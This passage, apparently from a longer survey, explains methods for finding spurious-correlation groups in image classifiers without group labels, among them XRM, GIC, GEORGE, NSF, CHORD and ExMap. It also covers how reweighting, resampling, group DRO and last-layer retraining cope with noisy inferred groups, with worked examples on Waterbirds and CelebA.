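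The new labels make the twins rely more on the shortcut. Suppose one twin confidently predicts "waterbird" for an image of a landbird on water that it hasn't trained on. The other twin then trains on that image with the label "waterbird", which fits the background. It can now fit the label without memorising the image or learning the bird's shape from it, so its predictions on the first twin's half follow the background more closely. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were for images in the two smallest groups, and the number of changed labels levelled off as training continued.

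Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM needs both held-out predictions and label changes. An ordinary network correctly classifies about 62% of test images in the worst Waterbirds group, so it would also classify many held-out bias-conflicting images correctly, and a partition based on held-out predictions alone would miss them.

XRM requires only class labels. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings by picking the pair with the most changed labels at the end of training. On Waterbirds, this number closely tracked final worst-group accuracy. Neither twin has trained on the validation set, so XRM can also divide it into groups, which can then be used to tune the second model. On CIFAR-10, a photograph dataset with no shortcut labels, the twins' errors were mostly on planes without a blue sky behind them and deer without a green landscape.

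Held-out predictions solve the memorisation problem, but they cannot show whether a confident mistake comes from a shortcut or from a wrong label. Pezeshki and colleagues mention a method that uses similar held-out mistakes to find wrong labels. XRM also still depends on the shortcut being the easier feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of a two-class Colored MNIST, where the shortcut matched only 10% of the test labels.

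| Intended feature | Training labels matched by shape | Training labels matched by colour | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, and so do the last two. XRM improves on ERM when shape is the intended feature, even in the third row, where colour is the weaker predictor. In the two rows where colour is the intended feature, XRM lowers accuracy by 28 and 35 points.

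### GIC: comparing two datasets

A second dataset can help decide which feature is the shortcut. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, assume that the shortcut's relation to the label differs between the training set and a comparison set, while that of the intended feature stays the same. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier on a network's features to predict a shortcut value $\hat a$ for each example. It minimises

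$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when $\hat a$ predicts the training labels well. The KL divergence is large when $\hat a$ predicts the labels differently in the two datasets, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time in the comparison set. A classifier that recognises the birds perfectly has a cross-entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0. One that recognises the background has a cross-entropy of 0.20 and a divergence of 0.49, so it scores better under GIC if $\gamma$ is above 0.4. If the background matches 90% of the time in the comparison set, the divergence falls to 0.017 and $\gamma$ must exceed about 12. If the datasets do not differ, GIC learns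 to predict the class, as ordinary training does.

The comparison set does not need class labels, because GIC can compare the images' features instead. Han and Zou therefore describe the method as needing no additional information. But in their main experiments they use the validation sets for comparison, and they use validation group labels to decide when to stop training. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, which provides the contrast GIC relies on. When no second dataset is available, they suggest resampling the training data according to a first model's errors, which again assumes that those errors reveal the shortcut. A comparison set that differs in some other way, such as in how people labelled it, could lead GIC to the wrong feature.

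GIC found more than 60% of the bias-conflicting examples on every dataset Han and Zou tested, and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and a coloured MNIST. Group DRO, used as the second step, reached 80.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with GIC's groups, compared with 77.2% with EIIL's groups and 75.6% with groups from an ordinary first model.

On CelebA, GIC's mistakes followed hair length. Of the faces it assigned to the wrong gender, 91.7% were women with short hair and the other 8.3% were men with long hair. Its inferred group of blond men therefore includes short-haired blond women, who belong to a much larger group, and resampling the inferred group would repeat them too. On Waterbirds, GIC tended to classify water backgrounds with prominent trees as land.

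Han and Zou argue that such mistakes can help when the second step blends images from different groups, because a short-haired woman breaks the link between blond hair and long hair better than a long-haired man does. They use this to explain why GIC's groups can outperform the true ones. However, GIC's groups did better on CelebA by just 0.1 points (89.4% versus 89.3%) and did worse on the other three datasets.

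The CelebA mistakes also show that an inferred group may follow a visible cue, such as hair length, instead of the intended attribute. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) object for this reason to inferring labels from a model's behaviour in general, and derive theirs from separate visual concepts instead.

### Spreading a few true labels

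If the shortcut is already known, a small number of true shortcut labels can specify which attribute should define the groups. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the shortcut, using a small set of examples with shortcut labels and a large set without them. The network is trained on the true labels where they exist, and on its own predictions for unlabelled examples when its confidence exceeds a threshold. It then labels only the training examples it was not trained on, so the procedure has to run several times to cover them all.

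A single threshold favours large groups because the network's confidence rises sooner on them. Spread Spurious Attribute fixes the threshold for the smallest group and sets the others so that every group contributes about the same number of examples. On CelebA, 5% of the validation labels included only 8 blond men. With these labels, blond men made up 0.68% of the examples used with a single threshold and 29.5% with separate thresholds. The table gives the share of each group that received the correct gender label.

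| Training of the gender predictor | Not-blond women | Not-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled faces only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| With predictions, one threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| With predictions, separate thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

Separate thresholds find more of the blond men but mislabel more of everyone else. If these rates hold for the whole training set, the inferred group of blond men contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women, compared with 940 men and 370 women with a single threshold. The partition is least reliable for the smallest group when there are few labels. Even so, group DRO trained on these groups reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.8% when the method had all the validation labels.

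*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) also starts from some true labels, but it avoids committing to one partition because errors in inferring the groups carry over into training. The method keeps the known labels and uses them to estimate each group's share of the data. At each training step, it assigns the remaining examples to groups in the way that gives the highest group DRO loss while roughly matching those shares, then updates the model to reduce that loss. If the true assignment also matches the estimated shares, this loss is never lower than the group DRO loss under the true groups. The estimated shares are reliable only if labels are missing at random, which may not hold when people choose whether to disclose an attribute.

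### Neural classification trees

The methods so far discard the partition once the second model has finished training. In the neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues, the partition becomes part of the classifier. Every training example starts at a node numbered after its class, and after each round it moves to

$$k_{t+1} = 2k_t + d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is 0 if the network predicted the example's current node and 1 if it did not. With landbirds at node 0 and waterbirds at node 1, a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird moves to node 1 of the next round, the hard landbird branch. Correctly classified landbirds move to node 0, the easy branch, and the waterbirds divide in the same way between nodes 2 and 3.

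The network then learns to predict these four nodes. In this second round, assigning a landbird from the hard branch to the easy branch counts as an error, even though the class is right. After $T$ rounds, the predicted class is the index of the highest-scoring node divided by $2^{T-1}$ and rounded down.

The first round lasts only one to three epochs because its purpose is to find the hard examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 18.6% after this round and 87.8% after the second. Each branch has its own small classifier built on its parent branch's features, and hard branches get an extra layer. The network also continues to train on the previous round's assignments. Without this, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 86.1% to 68.5%.

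To decide how many rounds to run, Garg and colleagues group validation images by the second-round branch that the network predicts for them, and take the lowest accuracy among these groups as a stand-in for worst-group accuracy. A further round must satisfy

$$p_t \geq p^* - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $p_t$ is the new value, $p^*$ is the best so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of images in the worst group. Otherwise training stops, and the round with the highest value supplies the final model. On CelebA, the value fell on average from 70.2% in the second round to 65.7% in the third. If the worst group had 1,000 images, the rule would tolerate a drop of 2.8 points and would stop there. The rule chose the second round in four of the five CelebA runs. A separate rule merges any hard branch with fewer than 20 training examples into its easy sibling.

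This stand-in needs no group labels, and Garg and colleagues also use it to choose the other settings. Across training, its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. It was only 0.43 on a version of MNIST with very few eights, where the task is to classify whether a digit is above 4. Ordinary training already reaches 93.9% worst-group accuracy there, so early errors are less informative about which digits are rare.

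The next table shows the share of each group that ended up in the expected branch after two rounds. Two of the datasets are new here. One contains photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions, and the other is a coloured MNIST with five classes of two digits each.

| Class | In the hard branch | In the easy branch |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 82.2% of those on water | 92.3% of those on land |
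| Waterbirds | 74.4% of those on land | 89.5% of those on water |
| Blond faces | 73.3% of men | 74.2% of women |
| Not-blond faces | 28.7% of women | 85.1% of men |
| Benign lesions | 47.3% of those without a patch | 99.7% of those with a patch |
| Digits 5 to 9 | 71.4% of eights | 86.4% of the others |
| Five-class coloured digits | 83.7% of those in an unusual colour | 98.7% of those in the usual colour |

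The low figure for not-blond women is unsurprising, since most women in CelebA are not blond. A hard branch can also capture a large share of a group and still consist mainly of other examples. After a third round on CelebA, the main branch descended from the hard blond branch held 60.3% of blond men and 14.1% of blond women. Applied to the training counts, these rates give about 840 men and 3,200 women. Garg and colleagues warn that this can happen when a small fraction of a large group is misrouted.

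They also offer a theoretical reason for giving each branch its own classifier. In a model with one shortcut feature and one intended feature, both with normally distributed noise, the best single linear classifier has a worst-group error of 15.9%. Two separate classifiers, one for bias-aligned and one for bias-conflicting examples, each have an error of 1.3%. But choosing the right classifier for an example requires knowing which kind it is. In this model, the two features don't provide that information without the label, so no classifier that uses only the features can have a worst-group error below 15.9%, with or without branches.

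Like the error set of Just Train Twice, the partition fails if the intended feature is as easy to learn as the shortcut. Later rounds cannot repair a bad first division because they only subdivide the existing branches. If the network classifies a bias-conflicting example correctly in the first round, that example ends up in a group split from the easy branch.

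## Inferring groups from a model's internal features

Errors are imperfect evidence of a shortcut, since label noise and difficult examples also cause them. A network that fits all its training data also makes no errors on that data. Even then, its internal features may still differ between groups. For example, a network that has memorised the label for a waterbird on land may still give that image features similar to a landbird's.

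Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why groups with different accuracy must be at least partly separable in a model's features. A network's last layer computes the prediction from the features alone, so two groups of the same class with the same feature distribution would have the same accuracy. The gap in accuracy can be no larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a model with 96.3% accuracy on waterbirds on water and 72.6% on waterbirds on land, the distance is at least 0.237, which still allows a lot of overlap.

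### GEORGE: clusters within each class

The method that Sohoni and colleagues built on this idea, GEORGE, has four steps:

1. Train a first model by ERM.
2. Take the activations of its second-to-last layer for every training example and compress them to one or two dimensions.
3. Divide each class into clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions.
4. Train a second model by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

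GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters and the type of compression. An example's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are tight and well separated. GEORGE doesn't need group labels, even for choosing its settings.

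GEORGE found its clearest clusters in the skin-lesion photographs, where 48% of the benign lesions have a coloured patch. It separated images with a patch from those without one more than 99% of the time. In 70% of runs, it also found a cluster of benign lesions, at least 77% of which had required a biopsy, though the class labels did not identify this group. But the second step did not improve the classifier on lesions without a patch, and neither did group DRO with the true patch labels. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are simply harder to classify.

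The clusters for the usual benchmarks were much less pure. The table describes the cluster that best matched each group and gives the precision and recall it reached or exceeded in every run.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, features from a pretrained network | 6% | 93% | 68% |

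On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. Kumar argues that precision matters less than recall for reweighting, because giving extra weight to a correctly classified bias-aligned example does little harm. This may explain why such impure clusters helped.

GEORGE's clusters had high recall on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups. At the rates in the table, the cluster for blond men contains about 1,200 men and 7,500 women. If the men had an average loss of 1.0 and the women 0.1, group DRO would use only the cluster's average of about 0.23, which hides most of the men's loss. GEORGE also did worse than group DRO with the two classes as its groups, so using these clusters was worse than using none. The lowest accuracy on any cluster was 70.8%, which overstated the worst-group accuracy.

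For both Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE selected a compression that reduces each example to a single number, its position relative to the first model's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by this number amounts to picking the examples that the model got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE is therefore closer to Just Train Twice on these datasets than its description suggests.

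When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.3%. The cluster for blond men held about 940 men and 70 women. But the BiT features had a lower silhouette score than the first model's features, so GEORGE would not have selected them automatically. They also gave worse results on the other three datasets. Without group labels, Sohoni and colleagues had no reliable way to choose which features to cluster.

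Clustering is also vulnerable to label noise. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE tolerated wrong labels only when each class had fewer mislabeled examples than its smallest group had members, and only if they discarded small clusters. They did not test label noise on Waterbirds because its smallest group is too small.

### Let Samples Speak: distance from the class centre

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, replace clustering with a simple rule. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector, or centre, of class $k$. For an example with features $z$ and label $y$, the relative distance is

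$$d = \lVert z - \mu_y \rVert^2 - \min_{k \neq y} \lVert z - \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

If $d$ is positive, the example is closer to the centre of another class than to its own. The method, NSF ("neutralizing spurious features"), treats such outliers as probably bias-conflicting.

Li and colleagues justify the rule with a two-class model. The labels are $y = \pm 1$, and each example has the features $(Ba,\, y)$ plus noise that is unrelated to the label. The shortcut value $a = \pm 1$ equals $y$ with probability $r$, and $B$ is the strength of the shortcut. The centre of class $y$ is then $\big((2r-1)By,\; y\big)$, and the relative distance is

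$$d = \begin{cases} -4\,\big(1 + (2r-1)B^2\big) & \text{if the example is bias-aligned,} \\ -4\,\big(1 - (2r-1)B^2\big) & \text{if it is bias-conflicting.} \end{cases}$$

The sign of $d$ separates the two kinds perfectly when $(2r-1)B^2 > 1$. This requires $B^2 > 1.11$ at $r = 0.95$ and $B^2 > 2$ at $r = 0.75$. With weaker shortcuts there are no outliers, so the method has nothing to correct.

Li and colleagues present this as an alternative to assuming that the shortcut is the simpler feature. But the condition has the same form as the one Fazla and Hashemi derived for a network to learn the shortcut first, with $B^2$ as the relative strength of the shortcut. The outliers are also a kind of error set, because they are exactly the examples that a nearest-class-centre classifier would get wrong. Such a classifier is too simple to memorise individual examples, although its features may already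 reflect memorisation.

NSF next estimates where each class centre would be without the correlation. It averages the outliers and the other examples of a class separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. In the model above with $r = 0.95$, the average of all examples in class $+1$ is $(0.9B,\, 1)$ and the midpoint is $(0,\, 1)$. NSF then learns to rescale each feature so that all examples move towards the midpoint of their class. The best rescaling shrinks the shortcut feature to zero and leaves the intended feature unchanged.

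Finally, NSF retrains the last layer on the rescaled features. Half of each batch comes from examples that were never outliers, and half from outliers that the rescaling moves back to their own class. In the two-class model, requiring outliers to move back also filters out wrong labels. Rescaling changes the features of a waterbird on land from $(-B,\, 1)$ to $(0,\, 1)$, which returns it to the waterbirds. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" goes from $(-B,\, -1)$ to $(0,\, -1)$ and stays with the landbirds, so NSF excludes it, whereas an error set would include both examples.

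In an ablation on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 87.9% with rescaling alone, 86.9% with resampling alone and 91.4% with both. When Li and colleagues estimated the midpoints from randomly chosen examples instead of outliers, the rescaled features gave 74.0%, so the outliers carry information about the background.

However, NSF learns from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, without its group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues had already reached 91.1% with randomly chosen images from that set. CelebA is a better test because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. NSF scored 84.3% there, about 4 points higher than LaBonte and colleagues did with random images.

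### CHORD: candidate splits from several encoders

A split based on one network's features may mix the shortcut with other variation within a class, such as pose or lighting. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extend NSF by looking for splits in the features of several networks, since a shortcut that is hard to isolate in one may stand out in another. They call each set of features a view. Their method, CHORD, works as follows:

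1. Compute features for every validation image with the network to be debiased (the target network) and with several pretrained encoders. For CelebA there are six encoders, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.
2. In each view, calculate the relative distances and split every class into outliers and other examples.
3. Apply each split to the target network's features. This needs only a list of which images are outliers, so the views do not have to share a format.
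4. For each split, find the midpoints and learn a rescaling, as in NSF.
5. Keep the outliers that this rescaling returns to their labelled class, provided they are also outliers in the target network's own features.
6. Combine the kept examples from all views into one set of weights, and retrain the target network's last layer with them.

An extra view uses the target network's own features, rescaled to emphasise directions that vary little within a class. CHORD includes this view only when it passes a numerical test. CHORD does not use the pretrained encoders after training.

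Because of the condition in step 5, additional views can never contribute an example that the target network's features do not flag. They can only change which flagged examples CHORD keeps and how much weight each one gets. The weight of example $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{v \text{ keeps } i} \frac{1}{K_v \, n_{v,y_i}},$$

where $V$ is the number of views that keep any examples, $K_v$ is the number of classes from which view $v$ keeps examples, and $n_{v,y}$ is how many it keeps from class $y$. If a view keeps 100 blond faces and 400 others, it adds $1/200$ to the sum for each of the blond faces and $1/800$ for each of the others. The weights therefore balance the classes and also reward agreement between views. Half of each training batch consists of kept examples drawn by weight, and half of examples that are not outliers in the target view.

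### What the ablations isolate

The most informative experiments with CHORD use CelebA, with the following worst-group accuracies.

| Version of CHORD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target network's features only | 84.27% |
| All views, every kept example weighted equally | 86.78% |
| All views, with CHORD's weights | 89.06% |
| All views, with the six pretrained splits randomised | 75.28% |

The first two rows show that the extra views add 2.5 points by changing which examples CHORD keeps. The weights add another 2.3 points, but this comparison does not separate the effect of agreement between views from that of class balance, since the equally weighted version has neither. The first row matches the published result for NSF.

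The last row tests whether the six additional splits need to come from pretrained encoders. Li and colleagues replaced each pretrained split with a random one that had the same number of outliers in each class, and left the target network's split and the final rescaling unchanged. Accuracy fell by almost 14 points, to 9 points below the version with no extra views. The content of the splits is therefore essential, and uninformative views do considerable harm. One likely reason is that every view has an equal share of the total weight, so six random views can outweigh the target view six to one.

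In a separate experiment, adding a single random view raised accuracy from 82.39% to between 83.20% and 83.84%, which suggests that about one percentage point of the improvement from an extra view may be unrelated to its content. Adding one real encoder to the version that scored 84.27% raised accuracy to between 86.32% and 87.78%, depending on the encoder. No single encoder was essential, and removing SwAV, one of the six, made no real difference.

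Step 5 protects against bad splits. Li and colleagues added only the CLIP view and corrupted its split to different degrees, with and without the requirement that outliers return to their class.

| CLIP split | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.90% | 85.90% |
| Half the outliers replaced | 84.38% | 85.06% |
| Fully random | 77.10% | 83.42% |

The requirement makes no difference when the split is good but recovers more than 6 points when the split is random. It evidently does not work with six random views at once.

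Li and colleagues also tried splitting each class by the target network's errors instead of by relative distances. Simply balancing the errors against the correct predictions gave 44.39%, but passing the same errors through the rest of CHORD gave 82.33%, close to the 82% to 84% that relative distances give with one view. Most of the improvement over a plain error set therefore comes from testing and rescaling the examples, not from finding them by distance. With all views, distances gave 89.06% and errors only 84.50%.

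Li and colleagues got most of these results by retraining the last layer of one trained network ten times. The advantage of several views does not depend on that network, since CHORD averaged 88.60% across three separately trained networks and the single-view version averaged 82.91%. CHORD also improved worst-group accuracy from 87.22% to 96.03% when gender became the label and hair colour the shortcut.

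### Clustering heatmaps

A network's features may describe parts of an image that have no influence on its prediction. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) instead clusters attribution heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It computes the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If the network classified a bird by its background, the heatmap should have high scores around the bird rather than on it.

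ExMap shrinks the heatmaps of the validation images, clusters them and combines each cluster with the class labels to form groups. It then retrains the model's last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group. Chakraborty and colleagues also applied this retraining to groups from GEORGE's feature clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA with heatmaps, compared with 91.7% and 83.3% with features.

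The advantage of heatmaps is thus about one point. Changing the second step appears to matter much more, since GEORGE scored only 53.7% on CelebA with group DRO. The comparison is inexact because Chakraborty and colleagues also clustered different features and used validation images. Their Waterbirds results, like NSF's, benefit from the balanced validation set.

Heatmaps work best for shortcuts that occupy a separate part of the image. Garg and colleagues left coloured digits out of their heatmap analysis because colour is a property of the whole digit, so highlighting a region would not reveal it. ExMap still reached 72.5% on a two-class Colored MNIST, against 39.6% for ERM and 71.7% for feature clusters, possibly because red and green digits use different input channels. ExMap had trouble with photographs in which people or other birds appeared beside the bird being classified.

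### Gradient probes on concepts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for the shortcut itself instead of the examples that conflict with it. For each class, they cut patches from the images that a trained network assigns to that class, and factorise the patches' activations into about ten non-negative vectors. Each vector is a candidate concept, such as "open water" or "feathers", which people can inspect by looking at the patches that activate it most.

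They then take held-out images that the network misclassifies and move the activations $a$ one gradient step towards the correct answer:

$$a' = a - \eta\, \nabla_a L.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. If the network misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the step tends to add "open water", because the network associates water with waterbirds. If it misclassifies a landbird on water as a waterbird, the step tends to remove "open water". A concept's score averages how consistently the step adds it in the first case and removes it in the second. The method still depends on errors, but uses them to identify a direction in feature space.

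Vitry and colleagues subtract the concepts that score above 0.55 from each new image's activations, without training a second model. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts instead gave 43.7% and 45.4%. They chose the threshold by checking which concepts matched the known shortcuts on Waterbirds and coloured digits, then reused it for CelebA.

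On CelebA, no concept corresponded closely to gender. The high-scoring concepts showed lips, eye make-up, hairlines or long hair, each of which only partly indicates gender. A method based on small image patches may be unable to represent an attribute that is spread over the whole face.

### What the features must contain

All these methods work only if the shortcut is visible in at least one representation, which depends partly on the network. Sohoni and colleagues found that a small convolutional network clearly separated individual digits within a class, while a fully connected one did not. BiT's features isolated blond men but never the rare eights. Using several encoders, as CHORD does, makes at least one more likely to reveal the shortcut. But CHORD still misses any bias-conflicting example that lies closer to its own class centre in the target network's features.

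Methods that keep the network's features fixed also need those features to contain the intended feature in a recoverable form. Li and colleagues list this among CHORD's limitations. If one channel mixes background with bird shape, shrinking that channel removes both, and a new last layer can't restore the shape. Vitry and colleagues think this happened on Colored MNIST, where suppressing the concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which held-out images they used to find the concepts. GEORGE avoids this limit by training a whole new network, but it still needs the first network's features to find the groups.

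## Training the second model on noisy inferred labels

Inferred labels always contain mistakes, and the second model's results can depend heavily on how its training handles them. On CelebA, for example, GEORGE's clusters gave very different results depending on how the second model used them.

### Three ways to use the same pseudo-groups

Suppose a first model has divided each class into flagged examples, which are presumably bias-conflicting, and the rest. Let $\hat L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on pseudo-group $g$, which has $n_g$ examples. Upweighting, resampling and group DRO all minimise a weighted sum

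$$\sum_g q_g\, \hat L_g(\theta), \qquad \sum_g q_g = 1,$$

and differ only in the weights $q_g$:

- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss of every flagged example by $\lambda$, as in Just Train Twice. This makes $q_g$ proportional to $\lambda n_g$ for flagged pseudo-groups and to $n_g$ for the others.
- **Resampling** draws equally often from each of the $G$ pseudo-groups, so $q_g = 1/G$.
- **Group DRO** shifts weight during training towards whichever pseudo-group has the highest loss.

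Suppose each of two bird classes has 475 bias-aligned and 25 bias-conflicting training images. In each class, the first model flags all 25 bias-conflicting images and 50 bias-aligned ones. The table shows the share of a class's total weight that goes to its bias-conflicting images.

| Second step | With correct flags | With the 50 wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 5% | 5% |
| Upweighting, $\lambda = 50$ | 72% | 30% |
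| Resampling to equal pseudo-groups | 50% | 17% |
| Group DRO, all weight on flagged images | 100% | 33% |

With correct flags, resampling makes the background useless for predicting the label, while $\lambda = 50$ overshoots and makes the opposite background predictive. With the wrong flags, no method can raise the share of bias-conflicting images above one third, because only a third of the flagged images are bias-conflicting. Resampling does worst here because it only equalizes the pseudo-groups.

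Group DRO can partly compensate for the wrong flags. If the 50 extra images are ordinary ones, the flagged images still have a higher average loss as long as the bias-conflicting images among them have a higher loss. Group DRO therefore keeps adding weight to the flagged images. Upweighting can do the same only if someone chooses a large enough $\lambda$ in advance.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive the effect of random errors on resampling. In their model, a share $c$ of each class is bias-conflicting and every shortcut label is wrong with probability $p$. The share that appears to be bias-conflicting is then $c_p = (1-p)c + p(1-c)$, and the true share after balancing is

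$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(1-p)\,c}{c_p} + \frac{p\,c}{1-c_p}\right).$$

Suppose a fraction $c = 0.05$ of the training examples are bias-conflicting, and the second model is trained with equal total weight on the examples labelled bias-conflicting and those labelled bias-aligned. If every label is correct, the truly bias-conflicting examples get 50% of the weight. Their share falls to 42% if 1% of the labels in each group are wrong, 25% at 5% and 16% at 10%. It falls this quickly because there are 19 bias-aligned examples for every bias-conflicting one, so even a low error rate adds many bias-aligned examples to the group labelled bias-conflicting.

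One can balance the pseudo-groups by weighting their examples or by discarding examples from the larger groups. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data. In their experiments, discarding gave more variable results, probably because it leaves less data and the outcome depends on which examples remain.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) replaces all-or-nothing group labels with probabilities. An image whose background shows both land and water might count 60% towards one group's loss and 40% towards the other's. With the same shortcut predictors, this raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points on Waterbirds and by 0 to 1.9 points on CelebA.

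### Why a large network can cancel the weights

Weights can lose their effect if the network is large enough to fit every training example. Consider an example whose score for the right class exceeds its score for the other class by a margin $m$. When $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore acts like a reduction of 4.6 in the margin, which is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins, so the weights have less and less effect.

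For logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, the classifier with the largest possible minimum margin. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that this solution favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the bird example, a classifier that uses the background has to memorise 25 images per class. If the bird's shape is unclear in 10% of all images, a classifier that uses shape has to memorise 50, so the solution favours the background. Their proof covers only a linear model with added noise features that make memorisation possible.

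They found the same pattern when they trained deep networks of different widths on CelebA, using the true groups to set the weights. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%.

Discarding images until all groups were equally small worked much better. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Discarding bias-aligned images reduces the number that a classifier based on the intended feature would have to memorise. Weighting does not reduce this number, and neither does repeating the rare images, which is a form of weighting.

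It is harder to know which images to discard without group labels. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ten datasets to compare ways of selecting a small training subset. Selecting difficult examples sometimes weakened the correlation between shortcut and label, but the weaker correlation did not reliably make the model robust.

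Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small enough for the example weights to matter. A penalty on large parameters limits how far the margins can grow, so the example weights keep their influence even in long training runs. Sagawa and colleagues found that in large networks, a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error but raised average error. Group DRO also needs such limits, even with true group labels. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it on Waterbirds for more than 100 epochs, its validation accuracy became unstable while its training accuracy stayed close to 100%.

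### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining avoids much of this problem because it leaves most of the network fixed. It can work only if the network has learned the intended feature despite relying on the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

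| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds when the backgrounds were removed. However, all three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds.

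Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed an item from a harder pair of classes, such as coat and dress or car and truck. When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new linear classifier fitted to the networks' features could identify the bottom half accurately when it showed clothing or a second digit. It could not do so for cars and trucks unless the training data contained some bias-conflicting images.

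Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses this information in three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and compute the remaining network's features for a smaller set with equally many examples from every group.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes many of them to zero.

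The method repeats the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averages the resulting classifiers. Balancing requires group labels, so the method does not by itself solve the problem of unknown shortcuts.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaces these labels with the first model's predictions. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. If the network gives the correct class of held-out example $i$ a probability of $\hat p_i$, the example's weight is

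$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. With $\gamma = 0$, the weights only balance the classes. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.05$ gets 52 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. A further penalty keeps the new last layer close to the original one, so that it doesn't sacrifice the bias-aligned examples.

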